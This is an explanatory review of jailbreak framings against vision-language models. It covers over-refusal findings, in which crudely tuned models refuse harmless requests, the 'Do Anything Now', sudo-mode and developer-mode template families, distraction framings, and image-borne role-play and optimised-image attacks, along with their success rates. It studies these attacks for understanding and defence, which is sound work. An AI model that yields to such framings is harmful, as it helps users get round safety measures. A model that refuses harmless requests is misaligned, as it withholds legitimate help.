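# Role-play, distraction and escalation framings in jailbreak prompts against vision-language models

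## Vision-language models, refusals and jailbreak prompts

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts both images and text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4V made this ability widely available in 2023, and the large commercial chatbots now routinely accept photographs, screenshots and scanned pages. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks need specialised software and access to the model's internals, while others use only ordinary prose. In these, the attacker changes the context around the forbidden request by casting the model as a character, burying the request in another task, or claiming an authority that lifts the rules. People first wrote such prompts for text-only chatbots, and attackers now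 combine them with one another and with images.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and computes everything else from these vectors. An image has no text tokens, so a vision-language model needs another way to produce vectors of the same kind. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describe the typical design as an image encoder, a pre-trained language model, and an interface between them.

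The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector of features for each one. The interface, usually called a projector or merger, converts each vector to the length that the language model expects. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the language model as receiving the converted vectors joined end to end with the embeddings of the text. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, the merger is a small neural network that compresses each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A picture of 32 × 32 patches would therefore give 1,024 vectors and 256 visual tokens.

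The model then inserts those visual tokens into the text sequence. In the model described in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (Youtu Foundation Model Team, 2026), the text sequence holds placeholders for the picture, and the image features replace the placeholders' embeddings. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in an older Qwen model, where the image vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token". Designs differ (Qwen3-VL also adds image features inside the first three layers of its language model), but the language model ends up with one sequence, and a sentence in a photograph can influence the next word just as a typed sentence can. The picture often takes up most of that sequence. *AdaptVision* (2025) reports up to 20 times as many visual tokens as text tokens in typical tasks.

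### Why most of these models begin as text-only models

Engineers traditionally build a vision-language model by teaching a finished text-only model to use images. They use this approach, called late fusion, mainly because it costs less. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaViL*, trained one model from scratch on image-caption pairs and another that started from a pre-trained language model. The model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much data to reach a comparable loss (the measure of prediction error), and it still wrote worse captions. The researchers suspect that the text in image-caption collections is too poor and uniform to teach a model language.

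To join the encoder and language model in Qwen3-VL, for example, the Qwen Team first froze both and trained only the merger, using about 67 billion tokens of captions, scanned text and similar material. They then unfroze everything and trained on roughly a trillion more tokens, including text-only data to preserve the model's language ability.

Developers are moving away from late fusion, in which images are added after the base model has been trained. The Youtu team lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that use early fusion, in which images are added while the base model is still in training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared the two methods on a fixed amount of data. Early fusion preserved performance on text and late fusion favoured performance on images, but the advantage of late fusion shrank as models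 grew. The largest model tested had only 3.5 billion parameters, so applying this trend to frontier systems is an extrapolation. Early fusion can still rely mostly on text, and multimodal data made up only 10% to 15% of the total in the early stages of Youtu-VL 2.0's training. With either method, the model learns most of its language habits from text, which is a good reason to expect that prompts written against text-only models will also work on vision-language models.

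### How safety training produces refusals

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and the resulting model has no consistent policy on what to refuse. Refusals come mostly from later training. In the simplest form of this training, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with the answers they want and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. Some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A second stage, reinforcement learning, has the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones.

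Both stages make the model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the harmful training examples, but neither gives it an explicit rule. The optimisation determines which similarities count. To test what a model learns, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts in a safety training set to remove the harm and keep the rest. A question about stealing papers from an office cabinet, for example, became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals already removed declined 3.6% of these harmless questions. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples alone, it declined all of them. When harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training, it still declined 71%, along with 45% of paraphrases that kept only the general meaning.

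When the fine-tuning data included a standard collection of harmless instructions, the same model also refused 96% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When Xue and colleagues replaced that collection with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up prompts, the refusal rate fell to 1%. These were small, crudely fine-tuned models, and no developer would release one that refuses arithmetic, but the experiment shows that the harmless parts of a training prompt, even a phrase such as "can you help me", can become cues for refusal.

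Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that tests for it usually consist of harmless prompts containing risky-sounding words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes cases such as "shoot" in a competitive game and "liquidate" in venture capital. Readers see at once from the surrounding words that these uses are harmless, and a well-trained model has to do the same, so developers cannot simply train a model to ignore context.

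Context can also stop a model from refusing when it should. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives two prompts that ask for the same technical information. One is worded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more like a plan. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second, even though OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety policies before answering, which is closer to applying a rule than plain fine-tuning is. The published extracts of its reasoning show that the wording determined whether o3 consulted the policy. It did so only for the second prompt and went straight to the calculation for the first.

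Text outside the user's message also affects how a model handles requests. Anthropic found that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website than through the programming interface without a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation). The website's system prompt includes safety instructions. The opening of the answer also has an effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on Olmo-3-7B, a model with no chat training, in which the experimenters began the answer with an apology. The model then refused both unsafe and safe requests, including a question about how to stop a Python process.

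A refusal is a learned response to the whole input, of which the request is only one part. The model has no separate step that extracts the request and checks it against a list. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse, using three methods, and found that the method as well as the data affected how a model computes a refusal. No method achieved all three of their goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

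Companies now add other safeguards around the model. OpenAI describes a stack of trained refusals, separate classifiers that monitor for abuse, and detection after the fact. A framing that gets past the trained refusals may still be caught by the classifiers. The choice between answering and refusing has also become less stark. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI has trained for what Yuan and colleagues call safe completions, where the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets no reward, while a general, harmless answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6. The training is therefore based on the model's output and depends less on a guess about what the user intends.

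### Templates and framings

A framing is the context that a prompt puts around a request without changing what the user is ultimately asking for. A template is a fixed prompt with a slot that will take any request. For example, someone who wants a recipe for tomato soup could ask for it directly, or could use a template that asks for a short story in which a retired cook teaches a neighbour's child to make a dish, with a slot for the dish. With tomato soup in the slot, the model writes a story that includes the quantities and steps of the recipe. To get a pancake recipe instead, the user changes only the name of the dish.

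The story changes who is speaking, what genre the answer belongs to and what would count as a good answer, but the reader can still use the answer to make soup. This framing doesn't matter for soup, because the model would have answered the plain request anyway. It matters when the model would have refused the plain request, because the refusal depends on the whole input and the template supplies most of that input.

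The cook's story is a role-play framing, which gives the model a character or a fictional scene. Early studies of ChatGPT prompts called this "pretending" and described two other kinds of framing. A distraction framing, or "attention shifting", hides the request inside another task. A privilege escalation framing claims that the user or the model has an authority or a mode in which the rules do not apply. A composite template combines two or more framings. The cook's story would become a composite if the prompt also asked the model to translate the story into French and count the adjectives.

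Much of the appeal of templates is that they can be reused. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a test collection for vision-language models, draws on 78 publicly shared templates and 2,000 harmful questions. Any question fits any template, so these can be combined into 156,000 different prompts without rewriting a question. Luo, Liu and colleagues also use "template" for strings of characters that a computer search has found to weaken refusals. Such a string leaves the question unchanged, as a story does, but it gives the question no context and so is not a framing.

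In the formal definition of a jailbreak by Liu and colleagues, the attacker looks for inputs that maximize the expected harmfulness of the output while keeping the input's visible toxicity below a threshold, so that filters let it through. This definition fits attacks that disguise the request, but it fits many framing templates poorly because the harmful question is often inserted in plain words. These templates exploit how the model interprets the question in its new context.

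### Attacks that work through the picture

Framings are one of several families of attack. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists templates alongside attacks that perturb the prompt or the image. Vision-language models are open to three attacks that do not affect text-only models.

In the first attack, the attacker renders the text of the request as a picture, so the words reach the model through the image encoder and the typed prompt looks innocuous. In the second, the attacker types the request and adds a picture related to its subject. Luo and colleagues attribute the success of this attack to a lack of safety examples in most of the training that connects images to language. In the third, the attacker uses optimisation software to make many tiny changes to an image's pixels until the model's behaviour shifts, although a person may notice no difference. *AI Security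 in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a case in which such changes got past both the face detector and the toxicity detector of Google's Bard chatbot.

A related picture can also supply part of a framing, for example by showing the character the model is asked to play, so there is no sharp boundary between framings and image attacks. An optimised image is less like a framing, because it need not mean anything to a human viewer.

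### What the attacker can do, and how researchers count success

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In a 2025 presentation, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates the attacker's capabilities, such as control over the training data or the ability to send queries, from the attacker's knowledge of the system. The usual assumption for framings is the weakest, black-box access. Liu and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who chooses the inputs and observes the outputs but cannot see the architecture, the parameters or the gradients (the quantities that show how a small change to the input would alter the output). *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places role-play among the black-box methods. A white-box attacker has access to all of these internals. A gray-box attacker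 has partial access, which the same survey notes may include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.

Ordinary customers of a commercial chatbot have only black-box access, which is enough to use a prompt template. Attackers usually optimise images using white-box access to some model, though they can try the finished images on others.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful:

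attack success rate = requests that obtained a harmful answer ÷ requests tried

If an experimenter puts 200 harmful requests through a template and 46 of the answers are harmful, the rate is 23%. Measuring the template's effect also requires a baseline, which is the rate when the same model gets the same requests without the template. If 10 of the 200 plain requests get harmful answers, the baseline is 5% and the template has added 18 percentage points.

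A person, another model or a simple rule must judge which answers are harmful. Xue and colleagues used a rule that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. The rule is easy to apply, but it also counts evasive and useless answers as successes, which is one of several ways attack success rates can mislead. Xue and colleagues also ran the search on harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

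Companies sometimes publish refusal rates instead of attack success rates. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every other response had been harmful, the attack success rates would be 8.5% and 41%. The true rates may be lower, because a model can answer without giving the attacker anything useful.

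## Templates against text-only models and their transfer to models that see images

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

ChatGPT's users began trading jailbreak prompts soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. The best-known family asked the chatbot to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI character that no longer had to follow its maker's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest copy to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants began to appear in other Reddit forums and on Discord.

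Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets up to December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The researchers sorted these into 131 groups by counting the character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, linking the pairs that were close enough, and running a clustering algorithm on the links. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The few large ones lasted about 208 days, probably because people keep copying and adapting a prompt that works.

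Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active of these refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

The prompts grew longer as people revised them. The most typical "Do Anything Now" prompts averaged 426 tokens and relied mainly on the character. A later group averaged 934 tokens and combined role-play with privilege escalation, adding a claim that ChatGPT was in a developer mode, false statements about what the model could know, and an instruction to invent an answer if it had none. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models, which suggests that users were adding material to get past new safeguards. Most jailbreaks still remained close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and interactive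 stories, which makes them hard to filter by topic.

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The baseline is high because the questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and lobbying material, which the models often answered anyway. Some templates made the model less likely to comply. GPT-3.5 readily wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but declined when the same request came inside a template that had given it an unrelated purpose.

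People had written these prompts mostly for ChatGPT, but they also worked on other companies' text-only models. The best prompt for each model succeeded 91.0% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95.0% on Vicuna, an open model. Handwritten templates therefore transferred between models before anyone tried them on models with vision.

OpenAI responded with a new safeguard, and 39 of the 55 test prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023. The safeguard seems to have depended partly on recognising familiar wording. The most effective prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time on that version when unchanged, and 85.7% of the time after the researchers changed a tenth of the words.

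### Three strategies and ten patterns

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms "pretending", "attention shifting" and "privilege escalation" in a scheme that groups prompts by what they do, whereas Shen and colleagues grouped them by their wording. A revised version appeared in 2024 as *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*.

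Between February and May 2023, the team took 78 templates from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected them. Three of the researchers independently sorted the templates, starting from eight categories in an existing report. They then compared results, merged and added categories, and sorted the templates again. They ended up with ten patterns and grouped them into three strategies according to the intention behind the prompt.

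Pretending prompts change the context of a request but keep its intention. For example, a model playing a retired cook is still answering a request for a recipe, but as part of a role-play game.

Attention shifting changes the intention as well. The user might give the model the first lines of a story in which a cook reads a recipe aloud, and ask it to continue. The task is now to finish the story, and the model produces the recipe as a by-product.

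In privilege escalation, the user tries to remove the restriction itself. For example, the user might tell the model that it is now in a "head chef mode" in which no recipe is secret, and then ask for the recipe directly.

| Strategy | Pattern | What the prompt asks the model to do | Templates (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role play | Take on a persona | 70 |
| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | Accept a responsibility to answer | 62 |
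| Pretending | Research experiment | Treat the request as part of an experiment | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | Answer as a supposedly superior model | 10 |
| Privilege escalation | Sudo mode | Enter a mode with administrator rights | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Simulate jailbreaking | Act out a jailbreak | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | Continue a given text | 3 |
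| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | Follow a line of reasoning | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Program execution | Work out what a program would print | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Translation | Translate a text | 1 |

The counts add up to more than 78 because a template can use several patterns. Pretending appears in 76 templates, or 97%.

The paper contradicts itself on the other two strategies. Its diagram gives privilege escalation 14 templates (18%) and attention shifting 6 (8%), while its text gives attention shifting the larger share. The pattern counts show that the diagram is correct. The three privilege escalation patterns add up to 14. The four attention-shifting patterns add up to 8, but one template uses three of them, which leaves 6 templates. The paper's summary of its findings therefore has the two strategies the wrong way round.

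According to Liu and colleagues, 71% of the templates use more than one pattern, so the early templates were already composite. Most of this mixing is mild, because giving the model a character and giving that character a duty to answer are closely related. Of the 76 templates that use pretending, 70 assign a character and 62 assign a responsibility, so at least 56 do both. Fewer templates mix different strategies. In the diagram, 13 templates combine pretending with privilege escalation and 5 combine it with attention shifting, which together make up 23% of the collection.

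Whether a prompt counts as pretending or privilege escalation also depends on the judgement of the person labelling it. Liu and colleagues class an invented AI with no restrictions as pretending, but a simulated "developer mode" of ChatGPT as privilege escalation. A "Do Anything Now" prompt could reasonably be classed as either or both. The taxonomy is more useful for listing the techniques in a prompt than for assigning each prompt to a single category.

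### How often the templates worked

Liu and colleagues wrote five questions for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time, including illegal activities, privacy violations and political campaigning. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, all from the first half of 2023, and repeated every combination five times:

5 questions × 8 scenarios × 78 templates × 5 rounds × 4 models = 62,400 queries

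Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. They counted a coherent answer to the prohibited question as a success and did not check whether it was accurate or would work in practice. By this standard the templates succeeded in 53.08% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 30.20% on GPT-4.

Both figures include a scenario about high-risk government decisions, in which the models answered every question with or without a template. This scenario alone adds 12.5 percentage points to any average over eight scenarios. Without it, the rates would be about 46% on GPT-3.5 and 20% on GPT-4.

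How much the templates added is harder to determine because the paper reports two different baselines. In one passage, plain questions almost never succeed outside the government scenario, which works out to roughly 13% overall for either model. A later table puts the rate for plain questions at 39% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, largely because both models answered every question about political campaigning. The templates added about 40 points on GPT-3.5 and 17 on GPT-4 if the first baseline is right, but about 14 and 1 if the second is. Liu and colleagues are often cited for the raw success rates, but without knowing the correct baseline, readers can learn little from those rates about the templates' effect on GPT-4.

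Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of request. For the scenario that Liu and colleagues call harmful content, which covers harassment, hate and violence, the success rate was 28.56% on GPT-3.5 and 3.49% on GPT-4. For privacy violations, the rate on GPT-4 was 19.79%.

The most effective patterns differed between the two models. On GPT-3.5, the research-experiment pattern succeeded 82% of the time and the translation pattern 76%. On GPT-4 these rates fell to 32% and 20%, and text continuation had the highest rate, at 40%. The two patterns that claim privileges most openly, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking, succeeded only 21% and 19% of the time on GPT-4, and less than 10% if the government scenario is again left out. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to recognise direct attempts to gain elevated access, and that prompts seeking the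 same access less openly are more likely to succeed.

That explanation is plausible, but these rates come from very few templates. Sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking have two each, and translation has one. The superior-model pattern, which has ten templates and also counts as privilege escalation, ranked in the middle on GPT-4. The data support only the conclusion that a few blunt claims of authority worked poorly on GPT-4 in mid-2023.

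Liu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later versions of each model using Cliff's delta, a statistic from −1 to 1 that shows how consistently one set of results exceeds another. A positive value here means that the templates worked less well on the later version. The average was positive for every pattern on both models. The largest declines were on GPT-4, at 0.65 for sudo mode and 0.59 for simulated jailbreaking, compared with 0.16 for logical reasoning. The values on GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.02 to 0.36. The models therefore became more resistant within a few months, most quickly to the prompts that were easiest to recognise.

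### The same templates with a picture attached

Luo and colleagues built the JailBreakV-28K collection in 2024 to test whether jailbreak prompts written for text-only models also work on vision-language models. Its handwritten templates are the 78 that Liu and colleagues had gathered.

Luo and colleagues generated 89,940 jailbreak prompts. Some used handwritten templates or computer-generated strings, which the researchers also call templates. Others rephrased the question using persuasion techniques, or disguised it with veiled wording and indirect reasoning. The researchers ran them all on eight text-only models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They then paired each prompt with four kinds of picture: a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph, and a generated image that matched the prompt's keywords. This produced 20,000 text-based cases, which they ran on ten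 open vision-language models. Another 8,000 cases used attacks that work through the picture.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, templates succeeded in 62.0% of cases with a blank image. With the other three kinds of image, they succeeded in 62.9% to 65.2% of cases. The table below gives the templates' success rates on all ten models and on the underlying language models alone.

| Vision-language model | Language model inside it | Language model alone | With a blank image | With other images |
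|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.8% | 62.0% | 62.9–65.2% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna-7B | 92.8% | 24.7% | 25.7–29.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.9% | 69.7% | 68.0–69.3% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna-13B | 84.9% | 55.9% | 52.5–57.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | LLaMA-7B | 82.3% | 69.9% | 68.5–70.7% |
| OmniLMM-12B | Zephyr-7B | 75.1% | 78.9% | 75.5–78.3% |
| InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B | 75.1% | 72.5% | 68.6–72.3% |
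| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-7B | 61.0% | 55.9% | 51.2–54.9% |
| Bunny-v1 | phi-2 | 50.2% | 50.3% | 47.2–49.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B* | 38.8% | 49.0% | 39.6–46.3% |

*Luo and colleagues tested the related Qwen1.5-7B on its own.

The choice of image made little difference to how often templates succeeded. On nine of the ten models, the success rates for the four kinds of image were within about five points of each other. If a blank image works as well as one that matches the topic, the attacks must succeed because of their text, and a defence that inspects only the image would miss them. The image mattered more for the other kinds of text attack. On InstructBLIP-7B, persuasion succeeded 32.7% of the time with a natural photograph and 53.5% with random noise.

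The table also supports the idea that vision-language models inherit weaknesses from the language models inside them. Both models built on Zephyr-7B are highly vulnerable, as Zephyr is by itself, and Bunny's results almost match those of phi-2. But the inheritance is incomplete, since the rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B differ by more than 30 points even though both contain Vicuna-7B, which complied with 92.8% of the template prompts on its own. The training that connects a language model to images changes how it handles long instructions, so a lower rate may only mean that the model has become worse at following elaborate prompts, not that it is safer.

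Luo and colleagues' prompt selection limits what can be concluded from their absolute success rates. They kept roughly the most successful 5% of the prompts they had generated, so 62% is the success rate of prompts already known to work, and the average public template would have done worse. The eight models used for selection included Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, and phi-2, the one inside Bunny. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Bunny, the test measures whether a prompt that broke a language model still breaks it after someone has added vision, which is a fair test but an easier one to pass than breaking an unfamiliar model.

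A similar problem arises because the researchers used the same judge both to select the prompts and to score the final results. The judge, Llama Guard, is a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. If it wrongly labels the answers to certain prompts as unsafe, those prompts are more likely to be selected and then counted as successes in the final results.

Selection also affects the paper's claim that text attacks are stronger than image attacks. The text attacks averaged 50.5% across the ten models, while the best result for any image attack on any model was 30%. Luo and colleagues describe no comparable selection for the image attacks, so part of the gap comes from comparing the best text prompts with ordinary images. The comparison between the four kinds of picture is unaffected because it uses the same 5,000 prompts for each kind.

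In a later experiment, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used a computer search to find strings of text that weakened refusals in two vision-language models at a time, then tried the strings on 14 others. They supplied no images. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the new model shared a language model with the two originals, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. These strings are not framings, but like the table above, the result suggests that text attacks tend to carry over between models that share a language model.

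### Why optimised images rarely carry over

Optimised images work very well on the model the attacker prepared them for. To use one against a closed commercial system, however, the attacker has to prepare it on another model and hope it works on the target too.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was optimised for, but almost none had any effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the original. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

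The researchers then tested cases where transfer should be easiest. They first used several models that had started from identical components and differed only in the amount of extra training data. An image prepared for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. They also prepared an image for a model partway through its training and tried it on later stages of the same model. After three passes through the training data, the score was only about 40%, slightly above the 30% without an attack. Transfer was strong only when they prepared an image against eight models nearly identical to the target, and few attackers have that many near-copies of a commercial model.

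Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that serious efforts had mostly failed, and they expected that a different optimisation method might do better. They suspected that images give the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token string can take about 10^100 different values, while a 512 × 512 pixel image can take about 10^2,000,000, so the optimiser can easily find an image that exploits some peculiarity of the models it was given.

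Gupta and colleagues offered a different explanation, which they set out in a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and reads its output from this list with a set of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute the same function while storing its information in a different arrangement. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. When the network multiplies the two, the matrices cancel and the output is the same.

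Now suppose that an attacker changes the input. Both networks compute the same function of the input, so the attack affects both equally. But suppose instead that the attacker adds a disturbance δ directly to the internal representation. The output of the first network changes by w · δ and that of the second by w · Qδ, and in general these are different. If Q is a random rotation, the second network is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one, and the typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

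√(2 / πH)

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, that comes to about 1.2%, so almost none of the attack remains.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text acts as input to a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a disturbance of the model's internal representation. Two models may interpret a typed sentence in much the same way but have learned different internal codes for pictures. A framing transfers because its meaning is available to any model that reads the language, whereas an optimised image depends on one model's internal code.

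The argument fits the experiments well, including a further result in which images did transfer between models whose internal representations of images were similar enough. It is still an analogy, because an image is also an input, and two models that computed the same function of the pixels would be equally vulnerable to any image. Gupta and colleagues think the argument applies most naturally to models that attach an image encoder to a finished language model. It is an open question whether the move to early fusion will make different models' internal representations more alike.

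### Later image attacks

Tests on newer models mostly confirm that the older optimised images do not transfer to them. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), ten models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.75% of requests accompanied by such images, and the lowest refusal rate among the ten was 92.5%. The same models refused only 59.85% of requests on average when the image contained a role-play, so image input alone does not explain the weakness.

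Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested two older attack methods by preparing images on one open model and trying them on five others. Without an attack, the five models gave harmful answers to 315 harmful questions 40.57% of the time. Images from one method barely changed that rate (41.46%), and images from the other lowered it to 20.00%.

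Cui and colleagues' own method did transfer. It reached 71.05% on the same questions. On three small or older commercial models it reached 32.26%, compared with 20.00% without an attack. The images that transferred had developed letter-like shapes, and Cui and colleagues suggest that many models respond to these shapes because developers train them all to read text in pictures. That would fit Gupta and colleagues' account, since an image containing something like writing relies less on a single model's internal code.

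By October 2026 optimised images also worked against much stronger systems. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report success rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that are 24.69 and 27.34 points higher than those of FigStep, an older attack that writes the request into the picture. Their method first collects examples of what the target model answers and refuses, then trains small classifiers to predict its behaviour, so it is not transfer in the strict sense. The attacker must therefore send the target many queries in advance, which gives the company that runs it a chance to notice. Still, the result qualifies the 2024 finding that optimised images work only on the model they were made for.

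### Old wordings on newer models

All the template success rates given so far are for models from 2023 and early 2024. They show where the framings came from and how they spread to models with vision, but not how a current model would respond. A vision-language model built on a language model that resists the old templates should inherit some of that resistance, just as earlier ones inherited the weakness.

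Cui and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their attack combines the image with a short text wrapper that prescribes how the answer should begin and alludes to an unrestricted mode. The wrapper has much in common with the templates that claim a privilege, though it is not one of the 78. The researchers also ran the text alone to see how much the image contributed.

On LLaVA-1.6, an older model, the text alone raised the success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 21.35% to 91.15%. On the same requests, it barely changed the rate for two models from 2025. Qwen2.5-VL went from 0% to 0.38%, and GLM-4.1V stayed at 2.12%. On a second, milder set of questions, GLM-4.1V gave harmful answers to 46.03% of the plain questions but only 7.62% of those with the text added. The added text seems to have helped the model detect harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered.

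In some 2026 tests, discussed under "What combining framings adds", old templates again did worse than a plain question, and text still mattered more than images. A well-known wording can thus itself become a cue for refusal, much as the harmless phrases in safety training data do. This is evidence against the effectiveness of the particular prompts people shared in 2023, but weaker evidence against role-play, distraction or claimed authority expressed in new words or partly moved into a picture.

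## Role-play framings carried by images

A role-play framing presents the answer as a character's speech or part of a story without making it any less usable. Developers want models to write convincing villains and stay in character, so they can't train them to treat everything a character says as advice.

Researchers use "role-play" to mean several things. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks against text-only models, groups role play, fictional framing and "benign context framing" into one family. Benign context framing places a request in a carefully chosen scenario to make it look less risky. The three labels correspond roughly to a persona, a fictional scene and a professional context.

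A persona is a character that the model itself plays, as in the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The model answers as that character, whose habits and scruples differ from its own.

In a fictional scene, the model is the author and need not play a character. The requested material is part of the story, for example a letter that a character writes. Game scenes with a rival and a score, discussed under "What combining framings adds", are one type of fictional scene.

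A professional context changes who seems to be asking and why. The user might say that a soup recipe is for a catering college's handout. The answer is then ordinary factual prose and requires no pretence. Unlike someone claiming special authority, the user accepts the rules and gives a reason why they permit the request. The stated context is often true, so this framing is the hardest of the three to refuse on sight.

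An image can supply any of these contexts. In the JailBreakV tests, the template was in the text prompt, and the accompanying image made little difference. Later attacks put the character or story in the image.

### A character in the picture

*Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was the first attack on vision-language models to put role-play in the image. Ma, Luo and colleagues describe it as the first to use role-play against these models at all, but JailBreakV, which shares several of its researchers, had already tried typed role-play templates. Each image in *Visual-RolePlay* contained a portrait of a disreputable character, a short written description of that character, and the harmful question. The typed text only asked the model to play the character and respond to the question.

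The tests covered four open models (LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL-Chat, OmniLMM-12B and InternVL-Chat-V1.5) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. The questions came from a held-out fifth of JailBreakV's 2,000 questions and the 320 questions of HarmBench, a standard test set. An attack counted as successful only if one judge model rated the answer harmful and another rated it relevant to the question.

The attack succeeded 28% to 38% of the time on the JailBreakV questions, which were not tried on Gemini, and 30% to 42% of the time on HarmBench, where the rate for Gemini was 38%. Plain typed questions succeeded an average of 10% and 12% of the time on the two sets. The paper's abstract reports a lead of 14.3 points over the two strongest earlier attacks, but the results section gives that figure as the lead over the weaker one. The lead over the stronger one, FigStep, which prints the request in an image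 without a character, was 9.8 points.

In the most informative control, the same character and the question are both typed, and the image is blank. This typed role-play averaged 20.8% on the JailBreakV questions and 28.3% on HarmBench, compared with 31.1% and 35.1% when the character was in the image. Using the image therefore added about 10 points on JailBreakV and 7 on HarmBench, out of total gains over plain questions of 21 and 23. Much of this difference comes from Qwen-VL-Chat, without which the image added only about 5 and 3 points.

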